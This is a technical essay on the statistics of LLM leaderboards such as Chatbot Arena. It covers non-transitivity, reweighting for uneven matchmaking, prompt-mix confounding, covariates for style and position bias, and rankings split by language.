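The clearest evidence on changing opponents comes from AI judges, which can compare every pair of models cheaply. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. They had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo compare all pairs of 20 models, judging each pair of answers twice in each order.

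Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline for a ranking. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and an average of 61% kept the same position between any two. If one score per model were enough, the rankings would differ only because of noise.

Those figures include moves of a single place, and some of the moves must be noise, since a limited set of prompts would cause some reshuffling even if the Bradley–Terry model were true. The study did not simulate how much reshuffling to expect from noise alone. It does establish that a published ranking from such a benchmark depends on the choice of baseline.

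The study's rates of non-transitivity on individual prompts depend heavily on how it counted ties. For four sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, and the rate was highest for three models of similar strength. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was non-transitive on 21% to 23%. But Xu and colleagues treated any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and they counted "A ties with B, B ties with C, A beats C" as a violation. Preferences that fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly can produce that pattern. If A has a 52% chance against B and B has a 52% chance against C, A has a 54% chance against C. Without the tie band, the rates fell to between 0.25% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and to 2% or less for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

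The win rates averaged over all prompts contained no strict cycle. When Xu and colleagues instead used a single judgment per pair, with the answers in random order, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude beat Qwen. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so careless measurement can create some of the misfit.

A milder departure remained in the careful version. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won 68%. Using Claude 3 Opus as the baseline therefore ranks GPT-4-Turbo above GPT-4o, even though the two tie when compared directly.

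HodgeRank classes less than 1% of the squared log-odds among these three models as cyclic. The inconsistency is about 33 Elo points around the loop, or roughly one and a half standard errors if AlpacaEval's 805 prompts count as independent votes, so it could be chance. But it makes the gap between the top two models depend on how the pairs are weighted. GPT-4-Turbo leads by about 11 points if all three pairs have equal weight, and the two tie if nearly all the weight goes to their direct comparisons.

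Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry to the results. With a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, this raised the Kendall rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 82.1% to 86.3%, so the number of model pairs ranked in the opposite order fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. Part of that gain may come from the larger number of judgments rather than the variety of opponents.

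In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) looked for cycles in the comparisons on each prompt separately. They took 80 questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, added four paraphrases of each, and had two AI judges compare all pairs of 20 models on every version. Versions with more short cycles gave rankings further from Arena's.

That association is weak evidence of real cycles in the models' strengths. Each version has only one verdict per pair, and a judge that picked winners at random would make a quarter of all triples cyclic on average. A high count may just mean that the judge was guessing on that question.

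The combined data fitted the Bradley–Terry model better. Huang and colleagues ran four checks on each of MT-Bench's eight categories, including a cyclic remainder and a test on held-out comparisons. With GPT-5 as the judge, two categories failed at least two checks, two failed one and four failed none. With the other judge, M-Prometheus-14B, no category failed more than one. On average, Bradley–Terry also predicted held-out comparisons slightly better than each pair's own past win rate did.

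Huang and colleagues' remedy is to discard the most cyclic versions before ranking, which brought the rankings somewhat closer to Arena's. This is reasonable if the cycles are noise, but if they are real, it removes evidence of misspecification and leaves a ranking that only looks more coherent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyzed human votes from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena battles. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 32 models, 74 of their 496 possible pairs and 15,001 votes. The paper compared the cyclic share of these votes with the share in 2,000 simulations from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The real votes were more cyclic, and this was still true when the minimum per pair was changed to 50 votes (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008).

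Human preferences on Arena probably don't fit a single scale, but the cause is unclear. The votes come from many prompts and voters. If different pairs of models were judged on different prompts, cycles could appear even if Bradley–Terry held on every prompt.

Tang and colleagues tested a much larger set, 1.49 million Arena battles among 129 models. Their standard test found no departure from the Bradley–Terry model. A second test, designed to detect cyclic patterns, rejected the model with p = 0.001. A third, which allows for matchmaking that depends on earlier results, rejected it far more strongly, although changes in the AI models or voters over time could also explain that result.

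### Are the departures large enough to matter?

With more than a million votes, a test can detect a departure too small to matter. Tang and colleagues therefore also compared how well each method predicted results, using average log loss, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time scores 0.693. On the Arena votes, ordinary Elo scored 0.6607. A method that gives each competitor several numbers, and so can represent cycles, scored 0.6611, and one that uses a separate win rate for every pair scored 0.6619. But on data from the card game Hearthstone, both richer methods beat Elo. The Arena results are good evidence that one score per model captures nearly everything predictable about an average Arena battle.

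This comparison is much weaker evidence about close ranks. Near an even match, misjudging a win probability by one percentage point raises the log loss by only about 0.0002, half the difference in log loss between Elo and the richer model. But one percentage point corresponds to 7 Elo points, the gap between Arena's top two models. The comparison also covers only battles that took place, so it does not measure how well the scores predict results for pairs that rarely or never met.

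Small departures from a single scale move a model's score less when the model has more opponents. Suppose each pair's true log-odds differ from what the best single scale predicts by about 20 Elo points, in a random direction. If two models each face 100 well-measured opponents equally often, these differences mostly average out, and the gap between the two models typically shifts by only 2 or 3 points compared with a fully balanced schedule. If each faces only five opponents, the typical shift is about 13 points.

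The departures average out only if they are unrelated. If a model does unusually well against a family of similar models, facing more members of that family raises its score further above the balanced value. A platform can check for this by refitting the scores without one developer's models and seeing whether the order of the others changes.

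## Can reweighting the votes undo uneven matchmaking?

Under its April 2026 policy, Arena can give some models extra battles, but it promises that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased", because the fit reweights the votes. Arena kept that sentence in a later version of the policy.

Inverse-probability weighting counts each vote in inverse proportion to the chance that its two models would be matched. This removes the bias from uneven matchmaking if every pair has votes, but it usually makes the scores noisier.

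### How the weights work

In its 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, LMSYS fits the scores that maximise

sum over votes of (1 / P(pair)) × log(predicted chance of the recorded result)

where P(pair) is the chance that a battle is between those two models. Out of T battles, a pair gets about T × P(pair) votes. Each vote has a weight of 1/P(pair), so the weighted total is about T for every pair, and the condition for model i becomes

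sum over j of (p_ij − predicted p_ij) = 0

A balanced schedule gives the same condition. In the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the weights for 1,000 battles are:

| Pair | Battles | Weight per vote | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 800 | 1.25 | 1,000 |
| B–C | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| C–A | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

After weighting, A wins 600 of 1,000 votes against B and 400 of 1,000 against C, or half of its total. B and C also win half of theirs, so the three models tie again. Without the weights, A led B by 58 points and C by 29.

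The weights also change the margins of error. A program that treated them as extra votes would count 3,000 votes instead of 1,000 and report a standard error of 9 points for every gap. The correct figures are about 18 points between A and B, and 26 between C and either of the others. LMSYS gets correct figures from "sandwich" standard errors, whose name comes from the shape of the formula:

variance ≈ H⁻¹ J H⁻¹

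H is the information matrix from before, with each vote multiplied by its weight. J has the same layout, but each vote contributes its squared weight times the squared difference between its actual and predicted result. A vote with a weight of 10 moves the scores ten times as far as an ordinary vote, so it adds 100 times as much to J.

If all the weights are 1 and the Bradley–Terry model is true, J and H are equal on average and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. If the model is false, they can differ even without weights. The sandwich formula is still valid then, as Huber and White showed in 1967 and 1982, in the sense that its intervals cover the scores that unlimited votes would give under the target mix of pairs. (C would still beat A 60% of the time, whatever their scores.)

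LMSYS checked the intervals on simulated votes and found that they contained the true scores about as often as intended, regardless of the number of AI models. But those votes came from a Bradley–Terry model, so the simulation did not test the intervals on votes that don't follow that model.

### The case for Arena's claim

Analysts who use inverse-probability weighting usually have to estimate the probabilities. A polling company, for instance, doesn't know how likely each person was to answer the phone. Arena picks the pairs, so it can record the exact probability for every battle. It also picks them at random, so visitors who see a rare pair should resemble those who see a common pair at the same time.

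The probabilities can change from one battle to the next in response to earlier votes. Suppose a pair has a 1% chance of coming up in the next battle, and its first model beats the second 60% of the time. If each of those wins counts as 100 and every other outcome counts as zero, the average per battle is 1% × 60% × 100, or 60%. If the pair's chance rises to 5%, the weight falls to 20 and the average stays the same. Arena can therefore favour new models or close rivals without biasing its estimate of any pair's win rate.

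None of this requires the Bradley–Terry model to be true. The weights also add little variance if most pairs have similar chances of meeting, and the policy describes sampling as "typically uniform" for public models. For pairs that keep meeting, the claim is essentially right, although "unbiased" is slightly too strong because maximum likelihood exaggerates gaps between models when there are few votes.

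### What the live leaderboard uses

Arena has described its live procedure less precisely than the 2024 formula. The 23 July 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announces "an improved reweighting scheme" that weights battles "inversely proportionally to how frequently they appear". The stated reason is that new models have fewer votes than established ones and retired models can't collect more, which concerns individual models rather than pairs. LMArena's announcement of Arena-Rank, the code behind its leaderboards, likewise presents reweighting as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly.

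Neither text specifies whether the weights depend on how often each pair of models has been compared or on how often each model has appeared. Outside researchers have interpreted the 2024 method as weighting by pair. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for example, weights Arena's win counts so that commonly sampled pairs don't dominate.

The choice matters in the three-model cycle, where A and B each appear in 900 of the 1,000 battles and C appears in only 200. One simple way to weight by model is to divide each vote by the product of its two models' battle counts. The A–B pair then has 47% of the weighted votes, and A still leads B by 24 points and C by 12.

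The changelog's wording also suggests that the weights come from observed counts instead of sampling probabilities. In the introductory example for Arena-Rank, LMArena supplies only the two models' names and the result of each battle, so any weights in that example would have to come from counts. Using counts is harmless while the sampling rule stays fixed, and can even work slightly better because it corrects for random variation in how often each pair is sampled. If a pair with an 80% chance of being sampled gets 812 battles out of 1,000 instead of the expected 800, weighting by count still gives it the same total weight as the other pairs.

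It is also unclear when the live leaderboard began to use weights. The 2024 paper presents them as part of its method, but LMArena lists reweighting among the recent upgrades to its code, which suggests that the older public code lacked it. The leaderboard did differ from the paper in how it calculated margins of error. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it had chosen sandwich intervals, but according to the changelog, the leaderboard used bootstrapping (refitting the scores to many random resamples of the votes) until it switched to a closed-form formula in 2025.

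The formula Arena uses still differs from the published 2024 formula. Since May 2026, Arena has included extra terms in the fit to correct for two biases in a new kind of battle, which begins inside an ordinary chat with one model. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that gave the earlier answers in the chat.

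### Pairs that never met

If two models have never been compared, there are no votes between them to reweight. Inverse-probability weighting therefore requires overlap, meaning that every pair in the target ranking must have some chance of being compared. The mathematics in the 2024 paper assumes overlap.

Arena's policy of retiring models breaks the condition, because a retired model can't meet models that arrive later. The weights can equalise only the pairs that did meet. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 still have different opponents after weighting, and the ranking relies on the Bradley–Terry formula to infer results for the pairs that never met.

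Reweighting does not help in the earlier five-player example. The four pairs that played each other met equally often, so their weights are equal and player 3 is still rated far above player 2, who is better. Other weights would not help either, because the fit reproduces all four observed win rates exactly, whatever the weights.

Dropping the Bradley–Terry model doesn't avoid the problem. In an appendix, LMSYS proposes a score based on averages of the pairs' log-odds. This score remains well defined when preferences form cycles, but calculating it requires a win rate for every pair of models.

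### Pairs that met only a few times

Suppose three models, A, B and C, are nearly equal. Voters have compared A with B 1,000 times and B with C 1,000 times, but A with C only 10 times. To give all three pairs the same total weight, each vote between A and C has to count 100 times as much as any other vote.

Weighting the votes raises the standard error of the gap between A and C from 15 points to 73. Without weights, nearly all the information about that gap comes from their battles with B. If A and C had split their ten battles evenly, flipping one vote would change the weighted gap by 47 points and the unweighted gap by about 1. Weighting also makes the estimates noisier for pairs with plenty of votes. A and B have met 1,000 times, but the standard error of their gap still rises from 11 points to 38.

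Survey statisticians measure this loss with an effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 3,000² / 102,000, or about 88. The weighted fit to 2,010 votes is about as precise, on average, as a fit to 88 votes spread evenly over the three pairs.

Whether that price is worth paying depends on the size of the bias. In the AI-judged comparisons of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the results were inconsistent by about 33 points around the loop. Suppose A, B and C have an inconsistency of that size, so that the direct gap between A and C differs by 33 points from the gap measured through B. The errors in the estimated gap between A and C, in Elo points, are then roughly:

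| Votes between A and C | Standard error, unweighted | Bias, unweighted | Both combined | Standard error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 21 | 26 | 73 |
| 100 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 24 |
| 300 | 12 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard error and the squared bias. In this example, weighting reduces the total error only when A and C have met at least about 150 times. With 10 votes, it removes a bias of 21 points but almost triples the total error.

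An analyst can compromise by capping the weights. A cap of 10 would count the 10 votes between A and C as 100 instead of 1,000. This would avoid most of the noise but leave some of the bias, because the scores would no longer reflect a uniform mix of pairs and would still depend somewhat on the schedule.

Arena reported in July 2025 that reweighting had also widened the confidence intervals on its real leaderboard and would produce more ties, especially where models have fewer votes, as on its leaderboard for questions about images.

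### Differences within a pair

A pair's weight multiplies all its votes equally, so it can't change the win rate within the pair. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time on programming questions and 50% of the time on everything else. If 80% of their battles are about programming, A wins 66% overall, which corresponds to a lead of 115 points. An even mix of programming and other questions would give 60%, or 70 points, but changing the pair's weight can't produce that result. It also can't correct for unusual voters within a pair.

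Reweighting can, however, partly correct for uneven timing. If Arena weighted each battle by the inverse of the pair's chance of meeting at that moment, votes from months when the pair seldom met would count for more, which would balance the pair's votes over time. This works only if the pair had some chance of meeting in every month. A weight based on the pair's total number of battles can't correct for timing, because it is the same for old and new votes.

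Weights on pairs are not enough to correct for battles that begin inside a chat. These battles have longer and harder prompts, as well as the two voting biases. Weighting a pair could not have removed the biases, so Arena added terms to the fit to handle them.

### Why should every pair count equally?

Even perfect weights only recover the ranking for one mix of opponents, in which every model in the pool counts equally.

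By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 models in Arena's pool were old ones that had almost stopped receiving battles. If every pair of models had met and counted equally, battles among the 38 active models would have made up only 2.4% of the total weight. About 85% of the weight in an active model's average win rate would have come from battles against models no longer in regular use.

As an extreme case, suppose X wins every battle against Y and the two do equally well against the other active models. But Y beats each of the 205 inactive models one percentage point more often than X does. Those advantages add up to 2.05 wins, more than the one win X gains from beating Y every time, so Y ranks above X. A developer choosing between the two would probably want a ranking based on a different mix of opponents.

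Removing old models from the public list doesn't necessarily remove their influence on the ranking. Arena explained in August 2025 that it still uses battles with unlisted models when fitting scores because they help reduce the scores' variance.

Adding models also changes the mix, as the earlier example with an exact copy of B showed. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models to measure how far a developer could exploit this. For each target model, they looked for the other model whose copies would help it most, then added ten copies of it along with all of that model's battles. Most targets that gained rose between one and seven places, but one went from 19th to 4th.

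The best model to copy is one that the target beats and that beats the target's rivals. Ten identical copies get the same score as the original, so the experiment is equivalent to counting the original's battles eleven times. Weighting by pair would not prevent this, because every copy forms a new pair with each rival, and each pair gets full weight.

The 15-place jump probably overstates what a developer could achieve. The dataset averages about 67 votes per possible pair, so a gap estimated from one pair's votes has a standard error of about 42 points. Fleisig and colleagues chose the most helpful model to copy after seeing the votes, then duplicated its battles, including the lucky results. A real copy would collect new votes, and much of that luck would disappear. The experiment still shows that a ranking can be sensitive to the pool of models, and developers often submit several similar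 models without intending to cheat.

In voting theory, a method has "independence of clones" if adding a redundant candidate doesn't change the ranking of the others. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that Elo-type ratings lack this property. The paper also describes a game-theoretic alternative that Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2018, which is unaffected by copies in two-player zero-sum games. It treats choosing a model as a move in a game and rates every model against the equilibrium mix of opponents, the mix that no single model can beat on average. In the three-model cycle, that mix gives each model one-third of the weight. If a copy of B joins, B and its copy share B's third, so all the models still tie.

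If one model beats every other, even by a little, the equilibrium mix gives it all the weight, and the rest are rated only by their results against it. A uniform mix avoids this dependence on a single model, but it lets old and duplicate models affect the order at the top.

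## What if models are judged on different prompts or at different times?

Two models can have equally many battles against the same opponent and still end up in the wrong order, if one of them mostly gets harder prompts. Suppose models A and B never meet, and each has battles only against C. A does better than B on both coding and writing:

| Battles | Win rate on coding | Win rate on writing | Share of coding prompts | Overall win rate |
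|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 40% | 70% | 80% | 46% |
| B against C | 35% | 65% | 20% | 59% |

A's overall win rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70%, or 46%. The same calculation for B gives 59%. From these rates, a Bradley–Terry fit puts A 28 Elo points below C and B 63 points above C, so B, the worse model, ranks 91 points above A. More votes in the same proportions would only make this wrong estimate more precise, and reweighting the pairs would not change it.

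Prompt type is a confounder here because it affects who wins and differs between A's battles and B's. A smaller difference than the one in the table would still put B ahead. Each extra percentage point of coding prompts lowers either model's win rate against C by 0.3 points, and A's real advantage is only 5 points, so B overtakes A once A's share of coding prompts exceeds B's by about 17 percentage points.

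An analyst who knows each prompt's type can correct for this by averaging each model's two win rates with the same mix. With equal parts coding and writing, A wins 55% and B wins 50%, so A leads by 35 rating points. A leads under any mix, as long as it is the same for both models. If A were better at coding and B at writing, the order would depend on which mix the analyst chose.

### Where the differences come from

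Arena's random pairing should give similar prompts to models active in the same weeks. Models judged at different times may have received different prompts, because the mix of prompts has changed.

Singh and colleagues tracked the languages of Arena's prompts from April 2023 to January 2025. Their chart shows English falling from over 80% to nearly 50%, but the figures in their text show a smaller change, with other languages rising from 23.9% to 43.5%. Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese jumped to 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025. The shares of mathematics, coding and multi-turn conversations also grew.

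Suppose a model beats a rival on 60% of English prompts and 50% of all others. Under the smaller of the two estimates of the language shift, its overall win rate would fall from 57.6% to 55.7% without either model changing. Its lead would shrink by 14 Elo points, twice the gap between Arena's top two models in November 2026.

A single popular model can also change what visitors ask for. In August 2025, Google's image generator "nano-banana" drew so many visitors that requests for images appeared in battles where the models couldn't produce them. Arena began filtering those battles out of its vision and text leaderboards in September.

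Voters can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses 1.8 million Arena battles to argue that people's standards have risen. If voters become stricter with both answers, they may still prefer the same one, but they will press "both are bad" more often. Where such votes count as ties, they pull win rates towards 50% and narrow the gaps between models. The effect on the overall ranking seems small, since scores based only on decisive votes had a correlation of 0.999 with scores that included ties. Models with close scores could still change places, because if scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, a correlation of 0.999 is compatible with typical differences of 4 or 5 points.

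Some evidence suggests that prompts differ only modestly between pairs in practice. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that Arena votes between two versions of the same model were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as decisive as the models' scores predict. To test whether this was because related models had been compared on unusual prompts, the paper sorted prompts into 24 groups by difficulty, language, coding content and turn, and reweighted each pair's votes to match the mix that unrelated pairs had faced. The factor was still 1.37. Dropping votes from each model's first four weeks, when Arena samples it heavily, made the effect larger.

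That check rules out prompt mix as the main cause of this one pattern. But it compares related pairs with unrelated pairs as groups, so one model from 2023 could still have been judged on very different prompts from one released in 2025.

### Retiring a model while the prompts change

If every model stayed in the pool, the same drift would affect them all. Singh and colleagues simulated what can happen when one leaves. They gave four models, A to D, different chances of beating one another on two tasks. B, for example, beat D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Most battles in the first phase used the first task, and the second phase used the second task more often. In one version all four models stayed to the end, and in the other D was removed after the first phase. They fitted both sets of results with Arena's published code.

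Retiring D changed the order of the remaining models. B and C ranked higher than when every model stayed, while A and D ranked lower. If D had stayed, and each phase had used only one task and had the same number of battles between B and D, B would have won 55% of them over both phases. Because D left after the first phase, B's win rate against D stayed at 90%. The fit estimates all the scores together, so this inflated win rate also affects B's position relative to A and C.

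Singh and colleagues chose the win probabilities themselves, so the simulation shows that such a reordering is possible, but not how large the effect is on Arena. A change in win probability from 90% to 20% corresponds to more than 600 Elo points, far larger than the 14-point shift in the language example.

Singh and colleagues also treat the ranking without retirement as the true one. That ranking is the right target for someone who cares equally about the old and new prompts, but someone choosing a model for today's prompts would want a ranking based mainly on the second task, which might match neither simulated ranking.

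On a real leaderboard, a retired model that was good at Russian would have missed most of the growth in Russian prompts, so its score would probably be too low for the current mix of prompts. Such errors would affect a larger share of open-weight models than of proprietary ones, because Arena has retired a larger share of them.

New models have the opposite problem, because all their votes are recent. Some of those votes may come from before release, when developers test models anonymously. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model tested this way "preliminary" until the model collects enough votes after its public release. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Such a reset removes votes collected under old conditions, but it can also increase the difference in timing between that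 model's votes and its rivals'.

### Battles inside ordinary chats

Arena deliberately changed its prompt mix in 2026. Besides battles, the site has a Direct mode, in which a visitor chats with one model. In February, Arena (2026) told users that a battle might occasionally appear during these chats and that they would return to Direct mode after voting. From March, the site converted 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. On 12 May, Arena began counting new votes from these battles on its leaderboards and planned to add the votes collected since March over the following month.

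The change brought in many more votes, which narrows the confidence intervals. It also shifted the prompts towards longer and harder requests, coding, and tasks with detailed instructions. The models in these battles also start with an earlier conversation, which is rare in ordinary battles.

To correct for voters' bias towards the left answer and towards models from the company behind the earlier answers, Arena added one term for each to the fit on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. A natural way to write the result is

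log-odds that the left answer wins = s_left − s_right + a × direct + b × (same_left − same_right)

Here "direct" is 1 for a battle that began inside a direct chat and 0 otherwise. "Same_left" is 1 if the left model comes from the same company as the model that gave the earlier answers, and "same_right" is defined the same way for the right model. The fit estimates a and b together with the models' scores.

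Suppose the company term, b, is 0.1 log-odds, or 17 Elo points. If a visitor has been chatting with an OpenAI model, another OpenAI model would win 52.5% of its battles against an equally good model from Google. Without the correction, companies whose models are popular in Direct mode would gain points from that popularity.

The correction assumes that the advantage is the same for every company and every kind of prompt. If one company's advantage is twice as large as the others', the correction will remove too little of it and too much of everyone else's. The correction also assumes that the advantage is pure bias. But a newer model might be better at continuing a conversation that its predecessor began, for instance because the two organise their answers similarly, and the correction would then remove a genuine strength.

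Neither term corrects for the change in prompts. A model retired before March has no votes from these battles, while a model released in the summer may have many. Skill at long coding requests can therefore affect the newer model's score more than the older model's.

The lack of ties in direct battles could also matter. Arena discards direct battles that the visitor skips, so every vote it keeps from them is for one answer or the other. Suppose a model wins 60% of decisive votes against a rival, and a quarter of votes in ordinary battles are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, ordinary battles give the model a lead of 53 points, while direct battles give it 70. Direct battles can stretch some gaps more than others, because their share of the votes differs between older and newer models.

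### What an extra term can remove

Terms like these are known as covariates. They come from sport, where a term for home advantage lets a team's score reflect its strength on neutral ground. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, writes the general form as

log-odds that i beats j in battle k = s_i − s_j + γ × z_ijk

where z_ijk is the covariate and γ is the size of its effect. The covariate has to change sign when i and j swap places, since anything that helps one competitor hurts the other.

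Yan simulated comparisons between numbered competitors in which the lower-numbered one always had the advantage. When the fit left out the covariate for that advantage, the largest error in the scores did not shrink as more competitors joined, so adding opponents does not remove the error if the same competitors keep getting the advantage.

Including the covariate works only if it varies enough within each model. If each model always wrote answers of the same length, the fit could attribute a model's wins to either length or quality, and no number of votes would separate the two. In practice, a model's answers vary in length from one prompt to the next, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of length.

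Arena's best-known covariates describe style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced "style control" in August 2024 in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, which Arena now publishes as *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added four terms to the fit, for the length of the answers and for their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The length term is

(length of left answer − length of right answer) / (sum of both lengths)

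Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length had the largest effect of the four terms. When the fit included all four, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

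Whether those positions are more accurate depends on what the ranking is for. Adjusting for the prompt makes the comparison fairer because the prompt exists before either model answers, but the length of an answer is part of what the model did. If the ranking is meant to show which answers people prefer, votes for long and well-formatted answers should count. If it is meant to show which answers are correct, adjusting for style makes more sense but can still go too far. Li and colleagues point out that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so correcting for length can also remove some of the credit for quality. They describe their analysis as observational and suggest randomised trials as the next step.

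Other leaderboards and later versions control for more factors. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and how positive an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Correcting for loading time is easier to justify than correcting for length, because a slow connection doesn't make an answer worse, although some users would still want a ranking that rewards speed.

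A single style effect may not suit every kind of prompt. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard, and made the fit without style adjustment the default there while it studied the question. The same problem could arise within a leaderboard. If length helps on essays and hurts on quick factual questions, a single length coefficient will be wrong for both.

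### Display order

Human voters on Arena favored the answer on the left, but AI judges can have a much stronger position bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, found that they kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. They picked whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%.

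Position bias can distort a ranking badly if some models always appear first. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) describes a tournament in which the software paired four candidate answers in list order, so the first-listed answer always took the first position. The order had almost nothing to do with quality, but Nvidia's Nemotron, acting as the judge, selected the first-listed answer on 67.5% of prompts, when 25% would be expected without a position effect. When DeepSeek was the judge, it selected the last-listed answer on 44.6% of prompts.

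The simplest remedy is to show each pair in both orders, or to choose the order at random. Neither model then has an advantage on average, but the fitted gaps between models still shrink. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated this shrinkage in *OSCAR*. Let D be the judge's chance of picking the first of two equally good answers, minus its chance of picking the second. For models of similar quality, the fitted gap is about 1 − D² times the true one. If a judge picks the first answer 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the fitted gap is only about 36% of the true one. If a voter picks the left answer 52.5% of the time, D is 0.05 and the gap shrinks by only about 0.25%.

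Shrinking every gap equally doesn't change the ranking. But some methods combine several judges and estimate how strongly each one responds to quality. A judge with a strong position bias then looks unreliable, even if it can tell good answers from bad ones. Liu and colleagues' OSCAR method fits separate terms for each judge's position bias, preference for long answers, and preference for models from its own family.

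Across four datasets, adding the position term lowered the prediction error on held-out comparisons by 14% to 23%. On MT-Bench, it also moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place, which matched the human votes. The lower error is the stronger evidence because it covers many judges and comparisons, whereas the change in first place is a single result on one benchmark.

OSCAR assumes that a judge's position bias is the same on all prompts. In *PRIMEAPE*, the bias was more than twice as strong in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French, so one number per judge would correct too little in some languages and too much in others. Liu and colleagues also give a case with two model families in which a change in the family term's effects exactly cancels a change in the scores, so we can't tell from the votes whether one family is better or its judges merely favour it.

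### Separate rankings and sparser graphs

Prompt type can't be added to the fit as an ordinary covariate. Such a covariate has to change sign when the two models in a battle swap places, and prompt type stays the same because both models answer the same prompt. Accounting for coding prompts, for example, requires either a separate coding effect for each model or a separate ranking for coding.

Arena publishes many category rankings, including ones for coding, hard prompts and eight occupational fields. A category ranking avoids mixing coding prompts with writing prompts, but it still relies on models having faced a similar mix of prompts within the category. It also depends on how well the platform sorts prompts. In October 2025, Arena removed prompts that only looked like code from its coding category and applied the new rule to old votes too.

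Narrower categories have fewer votes to spread across the same number of model pairs. Arena's Expert category contains 5.5% of prompts. If it received that share of the 9.24 million votes and ranked all 427 models, it would average fewer than six votes per possible pair, and its margins of error would be about four times as wide as the main leaderboard's. Arena reports that expert prompts separate models more sharply, which makes up for some of the lost precision.

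*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* makes the strongest case for splitting the votes. The paper analysed 89,193 decisive Arena votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. It fitted separate rankings for languages, language families, tasks and their combinations. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for language families, and Grok 4 came last among users of Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa. Rankings by language also had far wider gaps between models. Rankings by task alone were much closer to the overall one.

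The paper concludes that the overall ranking hides groups of voters with conflicting but consistent preferences. Models probably differ in how well they handle different languages, but several of the paper's figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear.

The paper reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against an opposing vote on the same pair of models. If every pair's votes split 64 to 36, exactly 72% would cancel, even if all voters had the same preferences and found the models close. The paper also found that five rankings could "cover" more than 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%. A vote is covered if at least one of the rankings used gives its winner a high enough chance of winning. With several rankings, this standard is easy to meet, because a ranking with wide gaps and its reverse would together cover nearly every vote, whichever model won.

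The wide gaps in the language rankings have a similar weakness. The paper accepted groups with as few as 50 votes and judged each ranking on the same votes used to fit it. Connecting 52 models takes at least 51 pairs, so 50 votes can't connect them all. A model that wins its only battle also has no finite best-fitting score. Small groups can therefore produce huge gaps by chance. Random groups of votes had smaller gaps than the language groups, but that comparison is informative only if the random groups were just as small. A fairer test would fit each language's ranking to half of its votes and check how well it predicts the other half.

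The paper gives an example of the problem from creative writing in Italian. Voters preferred an experimental Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an experimental Amazon Nova model, but nobody compared a model from the first pair with one from the second. The fit still ranked all four, placing o3 and Nova between Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. If no chain of other battles joined the two pairs, the software, not the votes, determined where the pairs fell relative to each other.

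An analyst can avoid splitting the votes by letting each model's score vary with the prompt in a single fit. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, give each model a basic score plus an adjustment for each feature of the prompt:

score of model i on prompt x = β_0i + x₁β_1i + x₂β_2i + …

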